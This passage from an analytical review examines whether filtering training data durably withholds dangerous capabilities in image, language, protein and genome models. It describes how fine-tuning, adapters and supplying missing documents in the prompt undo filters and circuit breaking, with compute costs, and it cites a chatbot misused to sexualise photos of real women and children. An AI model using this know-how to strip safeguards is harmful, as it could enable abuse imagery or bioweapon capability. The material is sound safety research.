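A personalised adapter works similarly, except that it stores the likeness for reuse. The original model can already draw varied faces from different angles and in different light, so a few photographs are enough to specify which face to draw. Creţu and colleagues tested this with three child actors who became famous after the training data was collected. Raters were about equally confident that the pictures showed the right child, wearing glasses, whether or not the model's training data had been filtered. The test used only ten pictures per child from each model and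 five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Curation can still affect only the other half of the combination, sexual imagery. A model trained without sexual images would have no examples of what it is asked to add, and might do it badly. Removing sexual images is therefore a better precaution against misuse of real people's photographs than removing images of children, although the experiments on children wearing glasses did not cover photo editing.

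Early in 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures without their consent. xAI restricted the feature after an international outcry. Because Grok ran on xAI's own computers, the company could restrict it for everyone at once, which the developer of an open model could not have done.

### How common the images are

Adapters for real people's likenesses are easy to obtain. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) analysed the descriptions of thousands of publicly downloadable image-model variants. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), reports that a single platform had nearly 35,000 variants designed to depict identifiable people. According to *Researchers*, an article by ASIS International, an association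 of security professionals, users had downloaded such variants almost 15 million times since 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. The download count doesn't measure how many pictures people made or how many of those were sexual, but the figures show that many users no longer have to collect photographs or train anything.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them taken down, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Videos account for the increase. The charity found 3,440 in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). About two thirds of the 2025 videos were in the most severe category under UK law.

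These totals imply that the number of still images fell in 2025, from about 7,000 to about 4,500. It then rose to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). These swings may partly reflect where analysts looked. The charity can count only the images it finds, so the figures omit those that people make on their own computers and never share.

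Reports from children suggest that editing real photographs is a growing part of the problem. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps children remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of pictures the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

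These figures are relevant to the fourth premise of the argument for curation, that people who want the capability have no ready substitute. For sexual imagery that premise is false, because older open models and thousands of adapters are already in circulation, and a developer who filters a new model cannot withdraw them. Filtering can still keep the new model from making matters worse, for example with more realistic pictures or longer videos than the older models can produce. The figures do not measure the effect of filtering training data, since they do not separate filtered models from unfiltered ones.

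### What the law now requires

Many countries criminalize realistic AI-generated abuse images of real children. They differ more on drawings and on images of children who do not exist. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, argues that even the United States and Britain differ widely. Most of these laws apply to people who make, own or share the images, but the European Union has extended its rules to the companies that supply the models.

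The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, and its new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company may not put a system on the EU market if producing such material is its intended purpose. A general-purpose system is also prohibited if two conditions hold:

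- Its design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification".
- It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training, screening of prompts and outputs, and abuse detection as possible safeguards, but does not require any particular one. A developer would struggle to rely on data cleaning alone if a dozen prompts were enough to get round it, because the result would be both foreseeable and reproducible.

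A filtered open model might not produce the material in response to any prompt, but do so after fine-tuning. Whether the developer has complied depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Training the model on new pictures seems more likely to qualify than attaching an adapter someone else has trained, which takes very little effort. The preamble says that the corrections expected of a developer should take account of how it released the system, including open-source release. This allows for the fact that a developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls, but leaves open how much it should have done before release.

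Other rules cover people who adapt or misuse a lawful model. The regulation prohibits using any AI system for the purpose of producing the banned material. In June 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a revised directive against child sexual abuse, which would cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by an international network of reporting hotlines, notes that the directive still needs formal adoption before member states can write it into national law.

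The new rules may also allow better evidence. The ban on systems that produce abuse material has an exception where national law recognises a defence, which, according to the preamble, can include testing whether a system complies. In countries with such a defence, authorised testers could directly measure what researchers have so far had to estimate using pictures of children wearing glasses as a proxy.

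## Bioweapon-related knowledge in language models

An image generator trained only on legal pictures can still combine them into illegal ones. Knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon seems harder to rebuild from permitted training data, because much of it consists of particular findings and procedures that do not follow from general biology. It also appears in a fairly small share of documents, which a filter may be able to catch. If filtering can durably withhold any capability, this is a likely candidate. The fullest public test compares language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with and without such material.

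### What the filtered models had not learned

Each of these models has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the public Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Experts wrote its 1,273 four-option questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The benchmark tests only facts, so a person or model could answer every question and still be unable to do the laboratory work.

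The answers to many of the questions are also easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions, and each chose correctly at least half the time. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed at random and independently.

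The researchers therefore added two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out those 405 questions. The other hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. This version leaves out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

| Model | All questions | Questions with shortcuts | Questions without shortcuts | Options hidden |
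|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strong filter used only the keyword search and discarded 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final one. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it also used the classifier and discarded 5.0% of documents.

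Both filtered models scored close to chance with the answer options hidden, but with the options visible they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, even on the questions without shortcuts. Some of the remaining lead is probably test-taking skill, because a question counted as having a shortcut only if all three of the other models guessed it, so questions that two of them could guess stayed in the no-shortcut set. Some of it may also be biology that the filter missed or that the models learned from neighbouring subjects.

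Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 questions about other subjects. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The filters did little harm to the models' other abilities. On a broad test of school and university subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. The weak filter raised the average over four general tests from 56.1% to 57.9%, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

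### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. They trained on the 24,453 research papers that accompany the benchmark, including those the exam questions were based on, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Ten earlier studies of similar attacks had stopped at 3,000 steps or fewer. For comparison, they ran the same attack on models protected by circuit breaking, which trains adapters after pretraining to scramble a model's internal activity whenever it processes the unwanted subject.

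Circuit breaking failed early in the attack, and a little fine-tuning brought the model back to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models also improved, but O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that these models were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end. They count a model as resistant if it stays below the unfiltered one, which is a loose standard. The gap before the attack was only about 8 to 12 points on the two stricter tests, so the attack could have closed much of it and their description would still hold. They don't expect a filter to withstand an unlimited amount of good data, and hope only that it will hold back people who have little of it.

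The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, while training one of the models from scratch took about 15,600 processor-hours on slightly older chips. At a rental price of $2.90 per processor-hour, the attack would cost just under $100. It did not achieve full recovery, so this is not an estimate of what full recovery would cost.

Fine-tuning on harmless text gives clearer evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not hidden. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking again quickly stopped working, although the training had taught the models nothing about the subject, but the filtered models' scores did not change. An ordinary company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

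O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models by directly altering their internal activity. This raised the filtered models' scores when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden. They suspect that the gain came from general tricks for multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology. They add that a stronger attack may exist, so their results show only the least that an attacker could achieve.

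One attempt to make filtering more durable failed. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the benchmark's papers so that the biology was wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. They hoped that correct biology would be harder to teach to a model with false beliefs than to one with none. The false papers seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. The researchers suggest that even false papers made the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helped them guess. They also suspect that, because the papers were rewritten separately, they contradicted one another too much to leave any consistent false belief.

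### Whether the data are the obstacle

If computing costs little, the filter's durability depends on how hard suitable papers are to collect. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the bottleneck, citing the benchmark's cost of more than $200,000. That sum covered all the benchmark's datasets and exam questions, including those on cybersecurity, so the biology papers alone must have cost less. The researchers suggest an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help.

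The papers were easy to get from PubMed, but knowing which ones to choose was difficult. The same is true of most material that a filter removes, because developers collect their training data largely from the public web, and anyone else can collect the same pages. If the dangerous knowledge isn't on the web, an unfiltered model would not have learned it either, so the filter makes no difference.

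The bottleneck argument therefore works best for knowledge that appears often enough in the training data for a model to learn, but is too scattered for an attacker to gather easily. Much practical know-how is plausibly like this, since a model can learn from passing remarks in thousands of documents that no reader would think to put together, but nobody has measured how much of the relevant knowledge is scattered this way.

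A developer's filter can also help an attacker, because the documents it removes are a ready-made collection on the unwanted subject that the attacker would otherwise have to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld this collection as a precaution, even though it is only a stand-in for dangerous material. A developer who filters out material that is actually dangerous has to guard the removed documents at least as carefully.

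An attacker can also start from a different model. O'Brien and colleagues tested six popular open models of similar size or smaller, and all scored higher than their own unfiltered model on the questions without shortcuts. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reached 64.6%, compared with 43.2% for the unfiltered model and about 34% for the filtered ones. The unfiltered model scored lower partly because the team stopped training once it had passed 50% on the full benchmark, to save money for more experiments. Still, the fourth premise of the argument for curation, that people have no ready substitute, is false for knowledge at this level, because a new filtered model can withhold only what existing models lack.

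### Giving the model the right page

Filtering did much less to stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the benchmark's papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. The small difference may reflect background knowledge that the unfiltered model could combine with the abstract.

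This test is easier than real use because the model always receives the right passage and nothing else. A real search returns pages that are irrelevant, mistaken or contradictory. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the page through a search tool can read it without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing when the page states the answer plainly, as it did here, but less so when the page is a technical paper the person can't follow, since language models are especially good at explaining difficult text. The experiment didn't test whether a filtered model can explain such a paper well, or combine information from twenty of them.

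When circuit breaking was added to a model trained on filtered data, the model usually failed to answer questions even if the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because circuit breaking interferes with any processing of the subject. Filtering and circuit breaking together also withstood worked examples in the prompt and direct changes to the model's internal activity better than either method alone. This is a good reason to use both on a closed model.

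An attacker can defeat the combination of filtering and circuit breaking in an open model by fine-tuning the model, which undoes the circuit breaking, and then supplying a passage with the missing information, which makes up for the filtering. None of the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this combined attack. Filtering still means the attacker has to find the right documents, but the model will use them once they are supplied.

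The ability to use supplied text could be an advantage in a closed model. A developer could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for approved researchers only, instead of training separate models for them and the public. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model without knowledge of a subject also has to reason about it at length from what it has just read, which gives the developer's monitoring software more text in which to detect a dangerous request.

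### Filtering at AI companies

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested filtering on a broader category, covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, and tested them on questions from the same benchmark. The filter lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they report the share of the lead over chance that the filtered model kept:

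(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Their headline figure of a 33% reduction comes from this. It is sensitive to small errors because both scores are close to chance. Each score has a stated margin of 0.4 points, and moving them that far in opposite directions gives a reduction as low as 25% or as high as 41%. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' two filters produced reductions of 42% and 46% on the full set of biology questions.

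At this setting, the filter caused no significant decline in the company's tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Scores also held up in harmless chemistry and biology, the subjects most at risk from a filter that removes too much. But the model Chen and colleagues started with knew little of what they wanted to remove. They also left to future work the question of how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning or prompting could restore, so the study is evidence about the model at release and not about how durable the loss is.

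Chen and colleagues also had the large model that did best on their test documents double-check whatever the smaller classifier had flagged. The resulting filter did not reduce weapons-related knowledge, and the score rose slightly. A developer who looked only at the classifier's accuracy would therefore have picked a filter that didn't work. The researchers suggest that the test documents, which an AI model had written, differed too much from real web pages.

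OpenAI reported filtering the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models from 2025, and its researchers also ran fine-tuning attacks on the models. O'Brien and colleagues describe these attacks as extensive but note that OpenAI did not report how many examples or training steps they used. Such attacks estimate how dangerous a model could become in the worst case, which is what a developer most needs to know before an irreversible release. They can't show how much of the remaining safety is due to the filter, because that requires a comparison with an unfiltered model trained in the same way. According to O'Brien and colleagues, no company that reported filtering for safety had described its method, how much data it removed or the precise effect of removing it.

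### Medicine as a stand-in

Training pairs of large models is expensive, and small models learn too little about weapons for filtering to make a measurable difference. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered out medicine, which small models can learn, and tried to preserve biology. Their models had up to 1.8 billion parameters.

The paper's main finding is that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. Its classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents, but a document-level filter flagged only 18%, so many of the documents it kept still had some medical content. The filter also wasted data, since about half the tokens it removed were not medical.

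Sorting tokens requires token labels, and no large set of them existed. The researchers made one with a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content, such as references to health. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated a medical feature less strongly, so that it covered a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier that needed less compute on these labels and ran it over the full dataset.

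The gap is easy to see in the models' written answers. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained without medical tokens wrote that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Its English was fluent and it had evidently learned about cold weather, but it did not identify a cold as an illness. The document-filtered model also confused the illness with the temperature, but then listed some correct symptoms.

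Rathi and Radford also tested how labeling errors affect filtering by randomly reversing some of the classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, while further errors had progressively smaller effects. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all of the medical text along with some text on every other subject. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left, but it performs somewhat worse in every subject. Filters that started 40% of the way through training were about ten times less effective than filters used from the beginning.

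Their tolerance of errors therefore requires plenty of computing power and a willingness to discard harmless text, and the researchers demonstrated it only in models with up to 521 million parameters. Randomly reversed labels may also do less damage than a real classifier's mistakes, because a real classifier might miss the same subtopic every time, which would leave the model with a complete account of it.

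### How a large slowdown can be cheap to undo

For their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford report compute slowdowns of 7,000 times from removing tokens and about 30 times from removing documents. Because they trained larger models on proportionally more text, training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 times therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller (the square root of 7,000), so the token-filtered model was about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters. By the same calculation, the document-filtered model was comparable to an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

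But the filtered model lacks only medical knowledge, so it has much less to learn than the small model, which is bad at medical text because it is bad at all text.

The way researchers measure loss makes the remaining distance look shorter still. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose that one token in ten in a medical paper is a specialist term. A model that has rarely or never seen these terms might give each a probability of one in a million. After a little fine-tuning, it has learned which terms are common and gives each one in a thousand. The average loss falls by

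0.1 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.69

Now suppose that one token in a hundred depends on a medical fact, such as which drug treats an illness, and that learning the fact raises the probability of the right token from one in a thousand to one in two. The loss then falls by

0.01 × ln(500) ≈ 0.06

In this example, vocabulary accounts for more than nine tenths of the improvement and is much quicker to learn than facts. A sample of 100,000 tokens would contain 10,000 specialist terms, enough to show which are common, but only 1,000 facts, most of which might appear once. A model could therefore match another model's loss on medical papers despite having learned far fewer of the facts in them.

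### What matching the loss leaves out

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the document-filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered one. The gap was small to begin with, since filtering had raised the model's loss on those papers by 0.21, which means it gave each token about 19% less probability on average. The comparison also favoured the filtered model, because the unfiltered one had trained on educational web pages and received no extra training on PubMed papers. The filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning how scientists write.

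The researchers also tested the models on medical exam questions at the point where they matched the unfiltered model on papers. The table gives the results for models with 521 million parameters. The extra loss is how much worse each model was than the unfiltered one at predicting the correct answers.

| Training method | Tokens needed to match on papers | Extra loss on exam questions before fine-tuning | Extra loss on exam questions once matched on papers |
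|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 120,000 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 180,000 | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 160,000 | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 1,580,000 | 5.33 | 2.32 |

None of the four had caught up on the questions. The document-filtered model was slightly worse at them than before. Its loss was 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it gave each token of a correct answer less than a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The question format may explain part of this, since training on papers also made the models a little worse at questions on unrelated subjects. Even so, training on 120,000 tokens had clearly not restored the missing medical knowledge. By contrast, fine-tuning removed most of unlearning's effect on exam questions almost at once, leaving the model about where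 document filtering alone would have left it.

This supports the idea that filtering held up so much longer in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment partly because they tested knowledge with questions. The choice of test may also explain why the two kinds of experiment disagree about unlearning. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers and found that document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning did. O'Brien and colleagues used questions and found filtering more than ten times as durable as the methods they compared it with. The experiments also differ in subject, model size and unlearning method, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same large models.

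Suppression during pretraining does best on the measure that uses papers. In the billion-parameter model, it raised the fine-tuning needed about 20-fold, for roughly 2% more training compute. When the researchers applied the same kind of suppression to a finished model with 521 million parameters, it added less than 10% to the fine-tuning needed. Suppression therefore seems to work because it alternates with ordinary training. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this may be because ordinary training keeps repairing the model's other abilities while suppression targets only medicine.

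Suppression's advantage looks smaller on exam questions. The researchers continued fine-tuning the billion-parameter models to 16 million tokens, far past the point where they matched the unfiltered model on papers. The suppressed model was worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model throughout. But by the end it was no worse than the token-filtered model, even though it had needed about nine times as much fine-tuning as that model to catch up on papers. Whether suppression is worth adding to a good token filter therefore depends on whether the developer wants to keep the model from writing like a medical paper or from answering medical questions.

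## Protein and genome models: when the missing data are public

O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting suitable text to be the hardest step for an attacker who wants to restore a language model's missing biology knowledge. For protein and genome models, biologists have already collected, labelled and published most of the data that developers leave out.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A genome is a much longer string in the four letters of DNA. Models learn from these strings much as language models learn from text. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns by predicting hidden amino acids. Evo 2, a genome model, learns by predicting the next letter. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares the patterns these models pick up to a grammar whose rules come from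 evolution.

These patterns are useful because organisms with badly damaged proteins tend to leave few descendants, so the training data consist mostly of sequences that work. A model can estimate the effect of a mutation by comparing two probabilities:

score = ln p(new amino acid | rest of the protein) − ln p(original amino acid | rest of the protein)

A very negative score means the new amino acid looks out of place and probably damages the protein. Medical researchers use such predictions to judge which variants of a human gene cause disease. Similar predictions for viral proteins could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

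### What the developers left out

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes training a 40-billion-parameter model, the largest in the project, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. They give safety as the reason in Arc Institute's 2026 post *Evo 2*. They also report using the model to design new bacteriophages, and 16 of the 285 they tested worked, so the worry about other viruses is plausible.

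The developers checked that the exclusion had an effect. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, likewise removed a large set of viral proteins from its training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made the model much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

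Both models are open, so their developers also need to know how easily someone could put the missing ability back.

### Matched models with and without viruses

The UK AI Security Institute published the most thorough test in October 2026. Maiwald and colleagues, who work there and at several other institutions, trained their own versions of ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full dataset had about 49.5 million proteins, each representing a cluster of similar ones. Four filters removed progressively larger parts of it:

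| Filter | Proteins removed | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect people | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At the largest size, the researchers trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters. They gave the models three tests. In the first, the models filled in hidden amino acids and were scored by their loss. In the second, they ranked mutations by effect and were scored by the rank correlation with laboratory measurements. In the third, they predicted which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds, and were scored by the share of correct answers among each model's most confident predictions.

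The table shows how much worse the models did on viral proteins when the filter removed all viruses.

| Parameters | Extra loss | Change in rank correlation | Change in correct contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No clear drop |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No clear drop |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

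An extra loss of 0.173 means the filtered model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average. The changes in rank correlation for the three smallest models could be due to chance.

Filtering hurt performance only on viral proteins. On other proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest size to the largest, rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered one.

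In the two largest models, the filter worsened predictions of how well a virus functions more than predictions of whether its proteins hold their shape. Proteins fold according to the same physics in every organism, so a model can learn much about stability from the data that were kept. Whether a mutation helps a virus also depends on how the virus lives, and a model can learn less about that from other proteins.

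### One family behind the average

These averages hide large differences between viruses. Among virus families with at least 20 proteins in the test, one family accounted for about 77.5% of the extra loss in the 3-billion-parameter model, though it supplied less than a fifth of the viral test proteins. The next family accounted for 6.6%.

Filtering hurt predictions most for this family because the unfiltered model was most accurate there. It typically assigned the correct amino acid a probability of about 35% in this family, compared with 19% in the next-best family. Filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered model had learned much less about the other families.

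The drop in the mutation test was just as uneven. It averaged 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements, but six of those sets belong to one family, where the drop was 0.342. The other 25 fell by an average of only about 0.07, and two families with 14 sets between them fell by less than 0.02. The researchers could be confident of a real drop only in the family that fell by 0.342.

An average like this can therefore make a filter seem to protect against viruses it barely affected, and the same filter would have looked much weaker on a test set with fewer proteins from one family. For most viruses on official biosecurity control lists, the extra loss at 650 million parameters was 0.070, compared with 0.361 for other viruses that infect people. A small gap is harmless if the unfiltered model is also too poor to be useful, but worrying if the filtered model has learned to predict those viruses from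 the kept data. Distinguishing these cases requires the absolute scores for each family as well as the difference.

### What it cost to undo

Maiwald and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. All the models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts in average performance. At $4 per processor-hour, matching the unfiltered model at filling in amino acids cost about $1 for the model with 150 million parameters, $14 for the one with 650 million and between $47 and $79 for the one with 3 billion. The range is wide because the researchers tested that model only four times during fine-tuning. Even for that model, recovery took less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining.

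By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models had not fully recovered after fine-tuning that cost a similar amount. The largest protein model recovered its ability to rank mutations for only about $16 to $23, sooner than it recovered its loss, so the difference does not arise only because loss is easier to restore than correct answers.

The headline compute figure also describes the viruses on which performance took longest to recover, mostly bacteriophages. At 650 million parameters, recovering performance on the group from the control lists took only about a third as much compute. The one dominant family did not distort the estimate, since performance on the other viruses recovered with similar compute when the researchers left that family out of the fine-tuning data.

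After the full fine-tuning run, the recovered model could still score noticeably below the unfiltered model on one or two of 45 sets of viral mutation measurements. But when the researchers trained both models further on laboratory measurements, their scores on viral mutations left out of training were within 0.001 of each other.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored some of the ability. After the largest filtered model was trained only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its rank correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viruses, the training closed 33% of the gap. It probably taught the model to rank mutations better in general, because the unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead. A laboratory that adapts a filtered protein model for ordinary work may therefore partly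 undo the filter without meaning to, although O'Brien and colleagues' language models recovered no biology from training on unrelated articles.

Experiments on Evo 2 support the same conclusion. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and used it to measure what fine-tuning could restore. About 29 processor-hours of fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's predictions and measured mutation effects in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also restored some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning. However, Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its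 training data had not been filtered.

Wei and colleagues found signs that Evo 2 had kept some relevant information. Without changing the model, they fitted a simple statistical formula that predicted mutation effects from Evo 2's internal activity with a correlation of 0.159. However, fitting the formula required thousands of laboratory measurements of viral mutations, and the same method reached about 0.10 when applied to an ordinary language model that was not trained on DNA sequences. Much of the result therefore came from the measurements and not from anything Evo 2 had learned about genomes. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and consider the model's current abilities not readily exploitable.

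### How far learning spreads between viruses

The two groups seem to disagree about whether a model can learn about one virus from others. Maiwald and colleagues found little sign of this. When they removed only the families that infect people, the 650-million-parameter model got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. But Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 could quickly learn to predict a virus that was missing from its fine-tuning data.

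The difference lies mainly in how closely the viruses were related. Biologists group similar species into a genus and similar genera into a family. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species of a genus, and after less than one processor-hour it predicted the missing species as accurately as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. A second genus gave the same result. When they instead left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, the model improved much more slowly. In one family, its uncertainty about the missing genus fell by about 20% but stayed higher than for harmless DNA. In a second family, much longer fine-tuning brought no significant improvement.

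Both findings can hold if models generalize well between close relatives and less well as evolutionary distance grows. Species in one genus have much of their sequence in common, so a model trained on the others has little left to learn about the last one. Different families may have very little in common. The studies also differ in method, since one removed data before training protein models and the other added data to a finished genome model. Nobody has yet measured generalization across the whole range of distances in a single model.

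The effect of filtering may also depend on model size. Maiwald and colleagues' widest filter also removed proteins from other organisms that resemble viral ones. Removing these relatives made no measurable difference in the smallest model, but in the largest it added 0.086 to the extra loss of 0.173 from removing viruses alone. Larger models apparently learn more from distant relatives, so a filter that removes only the target category may leave more of the capability intact as models grow. The widest filter removed more than five times as many proteins as removing viruses alone, but did not significantly harm predictions for the remaining non-viral proteins.

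### Whether larger models are harder to restore

The second disagreement concerns scale. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more.

The share is T / D, where T is the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery and D is the number of pretraining tokens. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, so their share rises whenever T does. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so their share falls as models get larger unless T grows at least as fast as model size.

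Suppose that T grows more slowly than the number of parameters, N, in proportion to Nᵃ with a between 0 and 1. The share then grows as Nᵃ when D is fixed and shrinks as Nᵃ⁻¹ when D is proportional to N. Maiwald and colleagues' figures fit this. Converted from compute to tokens, they show that recovery took roughly 0.3 billion tokens at 150 million parameters, 1 billion at 650 million, and between 0.8 and 1.3 billion at 3 billion. A model 20 times larger needed between two and five times as many tokens. If the researchers had also given it 20 times as much pretraining data, its share would have been between a tenth and a quarter of the smaller model's.

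This calculation is approximate, because longer pretraining would also have changed the gap that fine-tuning had to close. At 650 million parameters, the gap on viral proteins was still widening when training stopped. The ranges for the two largest models also overlap, so it is unclear whether T was still rising at that point.

An attacker pays for the total amount of computing, whatever its share of pretraining. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, that total rose with each increase in model size, and they suggest it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between 150 and 650 million parameters, the cost rose about twelvefold for a fourfold increase in size. If it kept rising that steeply, restoring the withheld capability to a protein model with 40 billion parameters would cost several thousand dollars, which would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

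### Predictions are not weapons

None of these tests measures harm. A model can accurately fill in missing parts of a viral protein without helping anyone make a virus, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects their scores to biological risk. ESM-2 is also weak on viral proteins compared with other models of its kind, so an attacker might gain more by restoring this ability in a better model.

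The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same architecture and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. The effect of size might differ in another model family or in repeat training runs.

They also tested only fine-tuning of all the weights, so cheaper methods may exist. Some protein models look up related proteins before making a prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on these. Arc Institute reports that other researchers found that Evo 2, a genome model, can learn from examples in its input, as text models can. Nobody has published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered biological models that can look up the missing sequences.

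### When anyone can download the missing data

Public databases label each protein with the organism it comes from, so Maiwald and colleagues could find the viral proteins without the error-prone classifiers that text requires. The first premise of the argument for curation, that a developer can find and remove the category, is nearly true for these models.

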